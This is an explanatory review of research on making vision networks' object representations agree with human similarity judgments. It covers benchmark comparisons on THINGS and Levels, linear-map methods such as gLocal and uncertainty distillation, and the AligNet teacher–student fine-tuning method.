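### Two complications in the 2022 scores

For supervised ImageNet classifiers, the published alignment score is the higher of two, one from the last hidden layer and one from the logits (the raw class scores before the softmax). In networks trained with an ordinary softmax loss, the logits consistently matched human judgments better. But when Muttenthaler and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on 12 other datasets, the last hidden layer nearly always worked better as input. The published score may therefore come from a layer that nobody would use in a robustness test.

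Whether large, diverse training sets improve agreement also depends on how the networks are scored. ViT-G/14 had the highest zero-shot score of the networks mentioned here, at 53.9%, but a large CLIP network, ViT-L/14, scored only 46.7%, below AlexNet's 50.5%. The advantage of image/text training became consistent only after Muttenthaler and colleagues applied a learned linear map to the representations. The image/text networks and ViT-G/14 then reached about 60 to 61.5%, while no ImageNet network exceeded 57%. The higher-scoring networks apparently contain more of the information people use, but some of them give it the wrong weight.

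More data of the same kind seems to add little. The image/text training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet the networks scored within about 1.5 points of each other. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that larger datasets alone would close the remaining gap between the networks and people.

### Which concepts the networks capture

Agreement also varies by concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that the VICE embedding predicts correctly, so that a perfect network would score 100%. They then sorted these triplets into 45 groups by the VICE dimension on which the two most similar objects had the highest combined value. A triplet of a fox, a cat and a telephone booth would probably go into an animal group, because the fox and the cat both have high values on an animal dimension.

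Networks represented food and animals well, mostly in the sense that a linear map could recover these concepts. They represented royal and sports-related objects badly. Without a linear map, ImageNet networks were the worst group on one of the animal dimensions, while image/text networks did well on it. For most networks, linear regression explained over 70% of the variance in the dimensions that matter most to human similarity judgments, and it generally fit less important dimensions worse.

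After the linear map, image/text networks and ViT-G/14 outperformed ImageNet networks most on royal and sports-related objects, possibly because these objects are related by use or association. A crown and a throne look quite different, and ImageNet's labels don't link them, but a caption might mention both.

However, large and diverse training sets did not help with every concept. ImageNet-trained ResNets with a cosine softmax loss had the best zero-shot scores for vehicles, where image/text networks were among the worst. The best ImageNet network also beat ViT-G/14 on tools, technology, paper and liquids. After the linear map, ImageNet networks were still ahead on outdoor objects and powdery things. Someone aligning a network for a warehouse or a laboratory would therefore benefit from scoring candidates on triplets of the objects that matter there.

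An average score can also hide how serious the mistakes are. On triplets where VICE predicts that almost everyone agrees, ImageNet networks chose the wrong image 10 to 30% of the time, while CLIP and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors. CLIP's low overall score must therefore come mainly from triplets on which people are less certain. Errors on the obvious triplets are probably more worrying for robustness, because they suggest that a network represents very different kinds of things as similar.

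### Better classifiers are not better judges of similarity

Two other studies found that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to similarity, using quite different human data.

In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) compared networks with people using the BAPPS dataset. People saw a small image patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur and the output of image-processing software. Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet, varying properties such as depth, width and training time, and measured how often each network chose the same version as people did.

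Agreement with human similarity judgments rose with ImageNet accuracy at first, then fell. The networks that agreed most with humans had about 20 to 40% ImageNet accuracy on the 64-by-64-pixel images used in the study. A six-layer ResNet scored 69.1 on BAPPS, ResNet-18 scored 68.5 and the much more accurate EfficientNet-B5 scored 67.2. An untrained network scores 64.3 and the human upper limit is 73.9, so the drop from ResNet-18 to EfficientNet-B5 is about 14% of that range.

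Kumar and colleagues could not explain the decline. They found no correlation between networks' scores and their sensitivity to distortions, and low-scoring networks did not necessarily rely more on fine detail. The result concerns distorted copies of one image, so it can't show that a weak classifier would also do well on THINGS, where the networks in the 2022 comparison showed almost no trend.

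*The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) used five datasets that are closer to ordinary similarity judgments. In three of them, people rated how similar two photographs are, how similar the things named by two words look, or how typical a photograph is of its label. The other two contain response times. People usually take longer to tell two similar pictures apart, and they respond faster to a picture after seeing a similar one.

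Günther and colleagues tested 26 networks, and the best overall was GoogLeNet from 2015, which has 7 million parameters and 66.3% ImageNet accuracy. Similarities from one of its layers correlated at 0.774 with people's ratings of photograph pairs. Networks with nearly 80% ImageNet accuracy did no better, and there was no clear relationship between performance and parameter count. The researchers tested every convolutional and fully connected layer and kept each network's best one. This should favour networks with many layers, which makes the strong results of the older, shallower networks more surprising.

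Günther and colleagues suggest that classification training puts too much weight on fine distinctions. Under the usual accuracy measure, mistaking a spotted salamander for a European fire salamander is as wrong as mistaking it for a toaster. They present this as speculation, but it fits the earlier argument that ordinary training objectives do little to organise broad categories.

### How more recent networks score before alignment

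The AligNet paper provides a newer test, because Muttenthaler and colleagues also scored their networks before aligning them. All eight networks are vision transformers. S, B and L stand for small, base and large, and So400m is between L and the giant versions in size. CapPa learned to write captions for JFT-3B images, and DINOv1 is the predecessor of DINOv2. The Cichy and King columns give Spearman correlations, and the others give odd-one-out accuracy.

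| Network | Training images | THINGS | Cichy | King | Levels, coarse | Levels, fine | Levels, class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | ImageNet | 39.3% | 0.08 | 0.14 | 40.1% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 34.9% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 36.1% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 34.8% | 0.04 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |
| DINOv1-B | ImageNet | 46.8% | 0.31 | 0.29 | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
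| DINOv2-B | Larger image set | 51.2% | 0.49 | 0.46 | 57.4% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| CapPa-B | JFT-3B | 40.6% | 0.37 | 0.30 | 43.0% | 49.4% | 70.4% |
| SigLIP-B | Web images with text | 43.2% | 0.28 | 0.33 | 46.9% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| SigLIP-So400m | Web images with text | 44.2% | 0.23 | 0.27 | 50.2% | 57.3% | 90.4% |

The importance of the training objective is well supported. ViT-B and DINOv1-B both use the base-sized transformer and were trained on ImageNet, but DINOv1-B, which learned without labels, scored almost 12 points higher on THINGS. A huge dataset does not guarantee a high score. CapPa-B was trained on JFT-3B, like ViT-G/14, but scored only 40.6%. However, CapPa-B is also a much smaller network, and the two scores come from different studies.

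Larger supervised networks did no better than the small one, which had the best THINGS score. ViT-B and ViT-L scored close to chance. The smaller vision transformer also scored higher in the 2022 comparison, with 40.3% for ViT-S/32 and 37.5% for ViT-B/32. The larger SigLIP network did slightly better than the smaller one on THINGS and clearly better on Levels, but worse on both sets of arrangement data.

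ViT-L had the highest class-boundary score of any unaligned network and the lowest THINGS score, so a network's ability to separate classes is a poor guide to its global structure. The choice of layer may partly explain the low THINGS score. The AligNet paper describes using the layer before the final linear one, but the 2022 comparison found that logits often match people better in supervised classifiers.

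DINOv2-B scored best on THINGS, both arrangement sets and the coarse-grained Levels triplets, but DINOv1-B did better on the fine-grained triplets. DINOv2-B's 51.2% on THINGS is slightly below the 52.2% that VGG-13, a network from the mid-2010s, achieved in the 2022 comparison. VGG-13 had an advantage because its score came from the better of two layers, but there is still little sign that unmodified networks were improving on this test.

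### Ecoset and Gemini

Choosing training images that better reflect what people see and care about might improve agreement. Ecoset, an image dataset by Mehrer and colleagues, was built partly to provide such images. In the 2022 comparison, however, networks trained on Ecoset agreed less with human judgments than those trained on ImageNet. After the learned linear map, AlexNet scored 51.3% with Ecoset and 53.8% with ImageNet. ResNet-50 scored 50.6% with Ecoset and either 53.7% or 56.1% with ImageNet, depending on which of two published versions was used. The AligNet paper later tested Ecoset networks on similarity judgments again and reports that they had severe difficulties.

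Language might help more, because it describes relations that ImageNet labels leave out. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this on Levels with two of Google's vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better unaligned vision networks at each level, or slightly better, but much worse than the networks fine-tuned with AligNet. Google has since released newer models, so these results can't be used to judge today's best systems. They show that a model could be far more capable than a vision network like DINOv2 and still have little advantage in judging similarity.

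### Dimensions that different networks share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for what 162 vision models have in common. Their results do not fit neatly with the expectation that networks trained with different objectives or data represent objects differently.

They gave each model 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 objects, and built a table S of the similarities between its representations of them. They then approximated S as WWᵀ, where W contains 50 non-negative numbers for each image. Each column of W is a dimension, comparable to those of a SPoSE embedding. For every pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one and measured how similar the matched dimensions were. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its matches in the other models, corrected for chance.

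The most universal dimensions scored 0.54, while dimensions from repeated runs on the same model typically reached 0.84, so even the best matches between models were far from complete. The universal dimensions mostly captured kinds of object. People asked by Mahner and colleagues to label a sample of dimensions found no pattern in 78% of the least universal ones and 4% of the most universal ones.

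Mahner and colleagues found that a model's average universality had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or parameter count (0.08), and that architecture had no significant effect. These results agree with the 2022 comparison. But they also found no effect of replacing ImageNet with ImageNet-21K, and they conclude that neither objective nor training data accounts for universality. That is harder to reconcile with the 2022 comparison, because models with more universal dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out answers better, with a correlation of 0.76.

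These findings can be reconciled, because a correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in human agreement unexplained, and training data and objective could account for much of that. In the 2022 comparison, training on ImageNet-21K raised the odd-one-out accuracy of several vision transformers by 6 to 7 points, so the data can apparently improve agreement with people without making a network more like other networks.

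The evidence against an effect of the objective is also weak. Among 23 ResNet-50 networks that learned different visual tasks from the same images, the type of task explained about 60% of the variation in universality. Networks that learned to recognise objects and scenes were the most universal. Two other comparisons covered only nine and ten networks, so they could easily have missed a real effect. One of them found a large difference between contrastive and non-contrastive learning that just missed statistical significance. But it doesn't repeat the 2022 comparison, because Mahner and colleagues count Barlow Twins and SwAV as contrastive, whereas Muttenthaler and colleagues count them as non-contrastive.

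Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models fine-tuned to match human similarity judgments, and universality increased in eight of them. Aligning a network with people may therefore also make it more like other networks, which suggests that fine-tuning on human judgments strengthens structure that many networks already partly have.

### Evidence that size matters

Size may have some effect. In the 2022 comparison, CLIP's ResNets improved steadily with size after the learned linear map, from 59.9% for the smallest to 61.1% for the largest. They shared a training set and objective, so the comparison is fairly clean, but the gain is only 1.2 points. CLIP's vision transformers showed no such trend. Marjieh and colleagues found a weak correlation between parameter count and agreement with Peterson and colleagues' similarity ratings, but did not systematically examine other explanations for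 it.

Studies of alignment with the brain more often find that size matters. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) studies how model size and dataset size relate to alignment with the primate brain and behaviour, and cites several earlier studies in which both appeared to matter for brain data. The ventral stream is the series of brain areas that supports object recognition, and the behaviour usually studied with it is recognising objects rather than judging their similarity. Ahlert and colleagues found that odd-one-out scores were only weakly related to other behavioural measures, so a scaling law for those measures cannot be assumed to hold for odd-one-out scores.

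The "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues proposes that models become more similar to one another as they grow. According to Mahner and colleagues, later work found that a model's width and depth can inflate measures of this similarity, and that after accounting for this, models share mainly local structure. Even if the hypothesis is right, models could converge on something that differs from human judgments.

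### Choosing a network

The safest approach is to score each candidate against human similarity judgments. Testing a network on the THINGS triplets requires processing only 1,854 images, which takes far less computing than training it. The score should come from the layer that will be used for classification. Testing on Levels can also show whether a network with a good average score represents global or local structure poorly.

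DINOv2-B is the best-supported choice among the eight networks in the AligNet paper for use without alignment. A network's initial score matters less if it will be aligned. SigLIP-So400m scored only 44.2% on THINGS, but Muttenthaler and colleagues chose it as AligNet's teacher, and a linear map raised its score to 61.7%. Image/text networks are therefore good candidates for alignment even when their initial scores are low. The choice of size can depend mostly on the computing budget, although larger supervised networks gained more from AligNet's fine-tuning than the small one did.

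For testing whether alignment goes with robustness, ResNet-50 networks trained with different classification losses are more useful than DINOv2-B and ViT-B, which differ greatly in alignment but also in training images and objective. The ResNet-50 networks share an architecture and a training set and have nearly equal ImageNet accuracy, but their odd-one-out accuracy ranges from 45.8% to at least 52.8%. If the better-aligned ones are no more robust, alignment that arises by itself probably contributes little. If they are more robust, the loss could still have caused both the alignment and the robustness, so the next step would be to change the alignment of a single network and test its robustness before and after.

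## Aligning with a linear map on frozen representations

The way to change a network's alignment that takes the least computation is to keep its weights fixed and transform only the vectors it produces. A linear map does this by multiplying each vector by a matrix, which rescales or mixes its entries. The same network without the map serves as a natural comparison. However, the map can only rearrange information that the vectors already contain.

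### Reweighting single features

Peterson and colleagues gave each entry of the vector its own weight. If f_ik is entry k for image i, the predicted similarity of images i and j is

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

This is the ordinary dot product when every weight equals 1. Finding better weights is a regression problem, with the products f_ik f_jk as predictors and the human ratings as the target. VGG's last hidden layer has 4,096 entries and each set of photographs has only 7,140 rated pairs, so an unrestricted regression could easily fit noise. Peterson and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and chose the penalty's strength by testing on held-out pairs.

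The weights raised the share of variance in human judgments that VGG explained from 58% to 84% for animals and from 19% to 67% for furniture. The weighted figures are inflated because held-out pairs could contain photographs that also appeared in training pairs. When the test pairs contained only new photographs, VGG explained 74% for animals and 35% for furniture. Studies that fit a map to human judgments should split the data by image, so that no photograph appears in both training and test pairs.

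Weights fitted to one set of photographs did not work for the others. Weights fitted to animals explained 11% of the variance for fruits, compared with 27% for the unweighted network, and every other transfer between two sets was also worse than no weighting. Fitting all six sets together raised the explained variance from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also fitted weights to five sets at a time and report 53% to 63% for predicting the sixth, but these figures are puzzling because the 63% for fruits is higher than the 53% they got by fitting weights to fruits directly.

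Peterson and colleagues also tested the weights on new photographs from the same six sets. They grouped the photographs by predicted similarity and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned groups based on the weighted VGG features more easily than groups based on the unweighted features, so the weights generalized beyond the photographs used to fit them.

### Fitting a full matrix

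Reweighting works only if the useful information is in separate entries. Suppose one entry measures furriness plus background colour, and another measures furriness minus background colour. No pair of weights can keep the furriness and remove the background, because both contribute equally to each entry. A full matrix can add the two entries, which cancels out the background.

This flexibility requires many more numbers. CLIP ViT-L/14 represents an image with 768 entries, so a full matrix W has 589,824 numbers where reweighting has 768. Attarian, Roads and Mozer worked on transforming network representations to predict human similarity judgments in 2020, and the 2022 comparison of pretrained networks fitted full matrices to the THINGS triplets. In 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues called a similar version the naive transform. It replaces each vector x with Wx + b and chooses W and b to minimise

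L_global + λ‖W‖²

L_global is the average triplet loss over the human answers. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and λ sets the weight of this sum. Muttenthaler and colleagues split the 1,854 objects into two groups so that no object appeared in both training and test triplets.

The naive map raised CLIP ViT-L/14's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 46.7% to 60.1%. Correlation with human data that the map was not fitted to also rose, from 0.36 to 0.73 on the arrangements collected by Cichy and colleagues, from 0.36 to 0.64 on those collected by King and colleagues, and from 0.26 to 0.69 on Peterson and colleagues' ratings. These datasets use other photographs and tasks, so the map had learned more than the peculiarities of the THINGS triplets. Maps fitted to Peterson and colleagues' narrow sets did not transfer this way, probably because judgments about fruits alone give little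 information about which features matter for other objects.

### How the naive map damages a network

Muttenthaler and colleagues found the nearest neighbour of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images before and after applying the map. Only 12.2% of the images had the same nearest neighbour both times.

The map went wrong by bringing similar THINGS objects too close together. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the otter and the warthog fell from 0.31 to 0.006, which makes the two animals almost indistinguishable. Curry and scrambled egg ended up 0.005 apart. When an otter and a warthog appear in the same random triplet, the third picture usually shows something quite different, so the loss falls as the two animals move closer together. Keeping them apart lowers the loss on very few triplets. The map also pushed unrelated things apart, and the distance between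 the cat and the traffic light grew from 0.29 to 1.38.

The aligned representations arrange broad categories well but lose much of the detail within them, and a classifier needs that detail to tell similar classes apart.

### The gLocal objective

To keep the detail, Muttenthaler and colleagues developed the global-local, or gLocal, transform. It minimises

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

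L_global is the same triplet loss as before and is the only term that uses human judgments. It moves broad categories into a more humanlike arrangement.

L_local penalises the map for disturbing an image's close neighbours, but barely penalises it for rearranging distant categories. For every ImageNet training image, a softmax converts its similarities to the other images into shares that add up to 1. The loss compares the shares before and after the map is applied. Suppose a cat's similarity is 0.9 to a tabby, 0.8 to a lynx and 0.1 to a toaster. At a temperature of 0.1, the shares are 73%, 27% and 0.02%. If the map swaps the tabby and the lynx, the loss rises from 0.58 to 1.04. If it instead moves the toaster from 0.1 to −0.5, the loss changes by less than 0.01.

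The last term keeps the map close to a uniform scaling. I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and w̄ is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal. The penalty is zero for a map that multiplies every entry of a vector by 3, which changes no cosine similarity. Stretching some directions more than others raises the penalty, so training does this only where it improves the fit to human judgments enough to outweigh the increase. The naive penalty instead pulls W towards zero and does nothing to preserve the original arrangement.

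α controls the balance between human judgments and local structure. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose α and λ by how well the map predicted human judgments on held-out objects, and 0.1 was best for both. They did not tune either setting on the classification tests below, which makes any gains there more convincing.

With gLocal, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour, and odd-one-out accuracy for CLIP ViT-L/14 was 60.05%, compared with 60.13% for the naive map. Preserving local structure therefore barely reduced alignment. Muttenthaler and colleagues also split the representations into the ten directions of greatest variation and the other 758. The first ten resembled those of the naive map and the rest resembled those of the original network, so gLocal combined new global structure with old local structure, as intended.

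However, most of the protection seems to come from the last term. A map with that penalty but without L_local kept 73.7% of nearest neighbours. Across four CLIP networks, adding L_local changed average few-shot accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and it slightly lowered average anomaly-detection scores for two of them.

### Learning from few examples and spotting unfamiliar images

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the maps on two kinds of task. In few-shot learning, a linear classifier learns from only a few labelled images per class, here five. In anomaly detection, the program gets images of one "normal" class and must detect new images outside it. It scores each new image by its average cosine distance to the five nearest normal images. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so guessing gives 50%.

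The table gives averages over six few-shot tests and ten anomaly-detection tests. The first two networks learned from OpenAI's collection of images with text, and the third from LAION-2B, a public collection.

| Network | Test | Original | Naive map | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Few-shot | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Anomaly detection | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
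| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Few-shot | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | Few-shot | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | Anomaly detection | 94.8% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

The naive map reduced few-shot accuracy by 12 to 20 points but improved anomaly detection for two of the three networks. Moving a category's representations closer together probably does less harm when the task is only to separate that category from everything else.

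gLocal helped most where the classes were broad. For CLIP ViT-L/14, few-shot accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9% on Entity-13 but only from 72.2% to 73.0% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The two CLIP networks trained on LAION data lost up to 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and on a set of textures. The results were also mixed when Muttenthaler and colleagues combined gLocal with Tip-Adapter, a method designed for few-shot learning with image/text networks. For the original CLIP ViT-L/14, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 45.8% to 64.5%, but the network trained on the smaller LAION-400M collection did worse on all six datasets.

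To check whether the content of the human answers mattered, they replaced each answer with one of the two images the person had not chosen and fitted the map again. These maps did slightly worse than the original representations and much worse than gLocal. So correct answers work better than wrong ones, but this control cannot show whether human answers work better than another source of information about broad categories, such as WordNet.

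These tests measure learning from few examples and spotting unfamiliar images. None measures how much accuracy a fully trained classifier keeps under distribution shift, such as on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet or corrupted images. Some, such as Entity-13 and Entity-30, include a shift in subtypes, but with five examples per class it is hard to separate the effect of the shift from that of having so little data.

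A pair of anomaly-detection tests on the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100 comes closer to isolating the shift. In the ordinary version, the normal training images cover all five subtypes of a group. In the shifted version, they cover only three, and the test uses the other two. gLocal raised CLIP ViT-L/14's score by 7.3 points in the ordinary version and by 13.4 points in the shifted one. The gain was larger under shift for all four CLIP networks, as expected from the lizard argument. But the shifted scores started lower and had more room to rise, so this is suggestive at best.

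Gains in few-shot accuracy may not carry over to classifiers trained on plenty of data, because a linear map makes no new linear classifiers available. A linear classifier computes v · x + c for each class. After the map it computes v · (Wx + b) + c, which equals (Wᵀv) · x plus a constant, so it is still a linear classifier on the original vectors. The map does change which classifier training finds, because penalties on large weights make the classifier rely more on directions the map has stretched and less on those it has squeezed. This effect matters a lot with few examples, when many classifiers fit the training data, but more examples usually narrow the choice. Consistent with this, Muttenthaler and colleagues found the largest benefits with little training data. A linear map could still improve a probe's accuracy under shift, but only by leading training to a different classifier that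 was already available.

### Fitting the spread of human answers

The triplet loss in gLocal uses hard targets, which treat the image a person chose as the correct answer. In the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues replace these with soft targets, which are estimated probabilities for all three possible answers. They call this method uncertainty distillation and use it to prepare the teacher for AligNet.

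The probabilities come from VICE, the embedding method that stores a mean and a standard deviation for each entry. Muttenthaler and colleagues draw 50 versions of the embedding from these distributions, compute the three probabilities for a triplet from each version, and average them. The new loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the human probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

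KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. For the fox, starfish and cat, the model gave probabilities of 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14 to the fox–cat, fox–starfish and starfish–cat pairs. Suppose the estimated human probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The three terms are then about −0.09, 0.05 and 0.07, which sum to about 0.02. The hard loss on the majority choice is still about 0.35.

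The two losses also change the model in opposite directions. Under the hard loss, the target probability for the fox and the cat is 1, so the model improves by making them even more similar. Under the soft loss, the target is 0.6 and the model is already at 0.70, so it improves by making them slightly less similar. Training on hard targets does not necessarily make a model overconfident. If many people judged the same triplet and split 60–20–20, averaging the hard loss over their answers would have the same effect on the model as the soft loss. But the THINGS answers cover less than half a percent of the possible triplets, and a single answer is weak evidence of how people would split. VICE estimates the split using what it has learned from millions of other answers, so the soft targets are less noisy, but they also include VICE's mistakes.

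The full objective adds only the penalty λ‖W − w̄I‖² and leaves out L_local. Fitting the map therefore requires no ImageNet images and takes less computation than fitting gLocal. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that the map does as well as gLocal on downstream tasks. On Levels, it matched or beat gLocal at predicting people's choices, disagreements and response times. Dropping L_local is a reasonable simplification, since it had added little to the earlier results.

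### Which information the frozen features hold

A linear map improves alignment with human similarity judgments far more for some networks than for others. The table shows how uncertainty distillation affects odd-one-out accuracy on the fine-grained Levels triplets and Spearman correlations with the Cichy arrangements.

| Network | Cichy, before | Cichy, after | Fine-grained, before | Fine-grained, after |
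|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 0.28 | 0.74 | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| CapPa-B | 0.37 | 0.73 | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 0.71 | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| DINOv1-B | 0.31 | 0.65 | 62.9% | 60.9% |
| ViT-S, supervised | 0.08 | 0.37 | 51.3% | 43.4% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 0.06 | 0.23 | 46.0% | 42.7% |
| ViT-L, supervised | 0.04 | 0.23 | 40.8% | 39.3% |

SigLIP-B started well below DINOv2-B but ended slightly above it. SigLIP-B's features evidently contained most of the information needed to predict the arrangements but weighted it incorrectly. Muttenthaler and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about CLIP in 2023.

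The supervised vision transformers improved much less, probably because a network can predict ImageNet labels without representing what different classes have in common, so its last layers may discard that information. DINOv1-B reached 0.65 after learning from the same images, so the images alone can't explain the difference, which again suggests that the training objective matters.

gLocal ran into the same problem with four older ImageNet classifiers. It lowered 35 of their 36 anomaly-detection scores, and for ResNet-50 on Living-17 the score fell from 98.3% to 89.9%. Few-shot accuracy rose on Entity-13 for all four networks but fell for every one of them on CIFAR-100, scenes and textures. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that gLocal works only if the representations already capture the concepts by which people organise objects.

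A poor result with a linear map does not prove that the information is missing from the network. An earlier layer may contain it, or the last layer may store it in a form that only a nonlinear map could extract. The penalty may also limit improvement in networks that need a large rearrangement. Some ImageNet classifiers do better than ViT-B, which reached 45.5% on THINGS after uncertainty distillation. The best ones in the 2022 comparison came close to 57%, though with a less restricted map.

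Fine-grained scores rose for the two networks trained with text but fell for the other five, by almost eight points for ViT-S, even though the penalty was supposed to protect local structure. These scores can fall even when performance on THINGS improves a lot, so a user who needs fine distinctions should check them separately after fitting the map.

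## Fine-tuning the whole network on humanlike similarity

Unlike fitting a linear map, fine-tuning the whole network on the THINGS answers can also change the earlier layers. Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this with DINOv1 and SigLIP-B, using many combinations of learning rate, weight decay and other settings. They then measured one-shot accuracy on ImageNet by training a linear classifier on one labelled image per class. In almost every run, the fine-tuned network did worse than the original. None of the runs matched AligNet on THINGS triplets either, even though AligNet's students never train directly on human answers.

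Lampinen and Greff blame the small number of images. A base-sized vision transformer has about 87 million weights, while the THINGS similarity judgments cover only 1,854 images. The network can fit these judgments by memorizing where those images belong, without learning anything that applies to other images, and it overwrites existing skills in the process.

This is probably not the whole explanation. In a separate experiment, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that AligNet kept most of its benefit with a hundredth of the images, or about 13,000. That is still seven times as many as in the THINGS answers, but the datasets differ in other ways. The THINGS task uses one photograph per object, so no triplet shows two pictures of the same kind of thing, and training on the data doesn't reward a network for keeping two tabby cats close together. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that two other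 differences matter. The THINGS triplets are random, and each answer is a single choice instead of a set of probabilities.

### Building the AligNet dataset

AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, uses a teacher network instead of people to label image triplets. The teacher is a frozen network with a linear map trained on people's answers from THINGS, without damaging the network's existing abilities. It can label triplets of any images.

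The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, which Muttenthaler and colleagues chose because it was the best image/text model on standard vision benchmarks at the time. It represents an image with 1,152 numbers, so the map has about 1.3 million parameters. Fitting the map by uncertainty distillation raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, about 85% of the way from chance to the noise ceiling. The teacher's labels therefore approximate human judgments well, but they include its mistakes.

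Muttenthaler and colleagues next grouped the 1.28 million ImageNet training images by their position in the teacher's aligned representation space. They used k-means clustering, which assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until little changes. They set k to 500 using the elbow criterion, which is the point where adding clusters stops making them much tighter. They describe the clusters as superordinate categories, a psychologist's term for broad groups such as animals or furniture. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 500 clusters average about two classes each, and most must be much narrower than that.

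Each AligNet triplet contains two random images from one cluster and one from another, such as two lizards and a telephone booth, or two lizards and a fox. If all three images were chosen at random, any two would share a cluster less than 1% of the time, so most triplets would be like the banana, elephant and fire engine, on which few people have a stable opinion.

The teacher then labels each triplet by computing the three dot products and converting them into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1, the temperature at which its map learned to reproduce estimated human probabilities. The probabilities matter because the teacher's first choice will usually be obvious. In both lizard triplets, the odd one out is almost certainly the image from the other cluster. But the probabilities can still show that a fox is closer to a lizard than a telephone booth is, and the students are supposed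 to learn this kind of information about broad categories.

The dataset contains ten million of the roughly 3.5 × 10¹⁷ triplets possible with ImageNet. Each image appears in about 23 triplets on average, compared with about 7,600 for each THINGS photograph. AligNet therefore has much less information about each image but covers almost 700 times as many images.

### The training objective

A student network sees the same triplets and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Muttenthaler and colleagues minimise

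(1/B) Σ KL(p, q) + λ‖θ − θ\*‖²

The sum runs over the B triplets in a training batch. For each triplet, p contains the teacher's three probabilities and q contains the student's. The KL divergence is the same measure that uncertainty distillation uses. θ is all the student's current weights, and θ\* is their values before fine-tuning. λ sets the strength of the second term.

The student's probabilities are the softmax of its dot products divided by a temperature of 100. Raw dot products can be large because they add up hundreds of terms. For example, two vectors whose 768 entries are all 0.5 have a dot product of 192. Suppose a student's dot products are 200 for the fox and the cat, 50 for the fox and the starfish, and 40 for the starfish and the cat. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives the fox and the cat nearly all the probability and each of the other pairs less than 10⁻⁶⁰. If the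 teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the KL divergence is about 61.

Dividing by 100 turns the dot products into 2.0, 0.5 and 0.4, the values in the earlier worked example. The student's probabilities become 0.70, 0.16 and 0.14, and the KL divergence is only about 0.02. The student picks the starfish at both temperatures, and its representations are identical. Training at a temperature of 1 could produce the same probabilities by shrinking every vector to a tenth of its length, but this would change many weights just to fix the scale.

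Muttenthaler and colleagues chose a temperature of 100 after trying several values, and used it for every pretrained student. For a network trained from scratch on AligNet, they used 1,000. Networks whose vectors have a different scale may need a different temperature.

The second term is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights since pretraining. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, which would gradually erase what the network learned in pretraining, whereas this term pulls them towards their pretrained values. However, it protects local structure only indirectly. Unlike the local term in gLocal, it does not depend on which images are neighbours, and a small change in the weights can sometimes have a large effect on the representations.

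This fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than training a network from scratch, according to the Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025). Muttenthaler and colleagues have released the dataset, the training code and the fine-tuned models, so many users can skip the fine-tuning.

### Which design choices mattered

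Muttenthaler and colleagues compared versions of the method mainly by one-shot accuracy on a range of image-classification datasets. The versions that scored best produced representations more useful for learning from few examples, but they may not be the versions that bring a network closest to human judgments.

Students trained on random ImageNet triplets did consistently and substantially worse than those trained on cluster-based ones. Using ImageNet's labels instead of clusters, with two images from one class and one from another, made almost no difference, so researchers can use labels if they have them and clusters if they don't. The poor result for random triplets supports the suspicion that direct fine-tuning on THINGS fails partly because of random sampling.

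Wang and colleagues faced a related problem when they collected judgments about named aspects of similarity. They wanted triplets with differences small enough that the best existing models didn't already match people, but large enough to teach a model something that would generalise. A random triplet of very different objects may not teach a model anything that generalises, because there is little consistent basis for predicting people's answers.

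Muttenthaler and colleagues varied the number of triplets over four orders of magnitude and found diminishing returns, with no further improvement on downstream tasks beyond ten million. The number of different images mattered less, and increasing it a thousandfold improved accuracy only slightly. A much smaller dataset may therefore be enough for a first test, but they varied the two numbers separately, so cutting both at once could reduce performance more than cutting either one alone.

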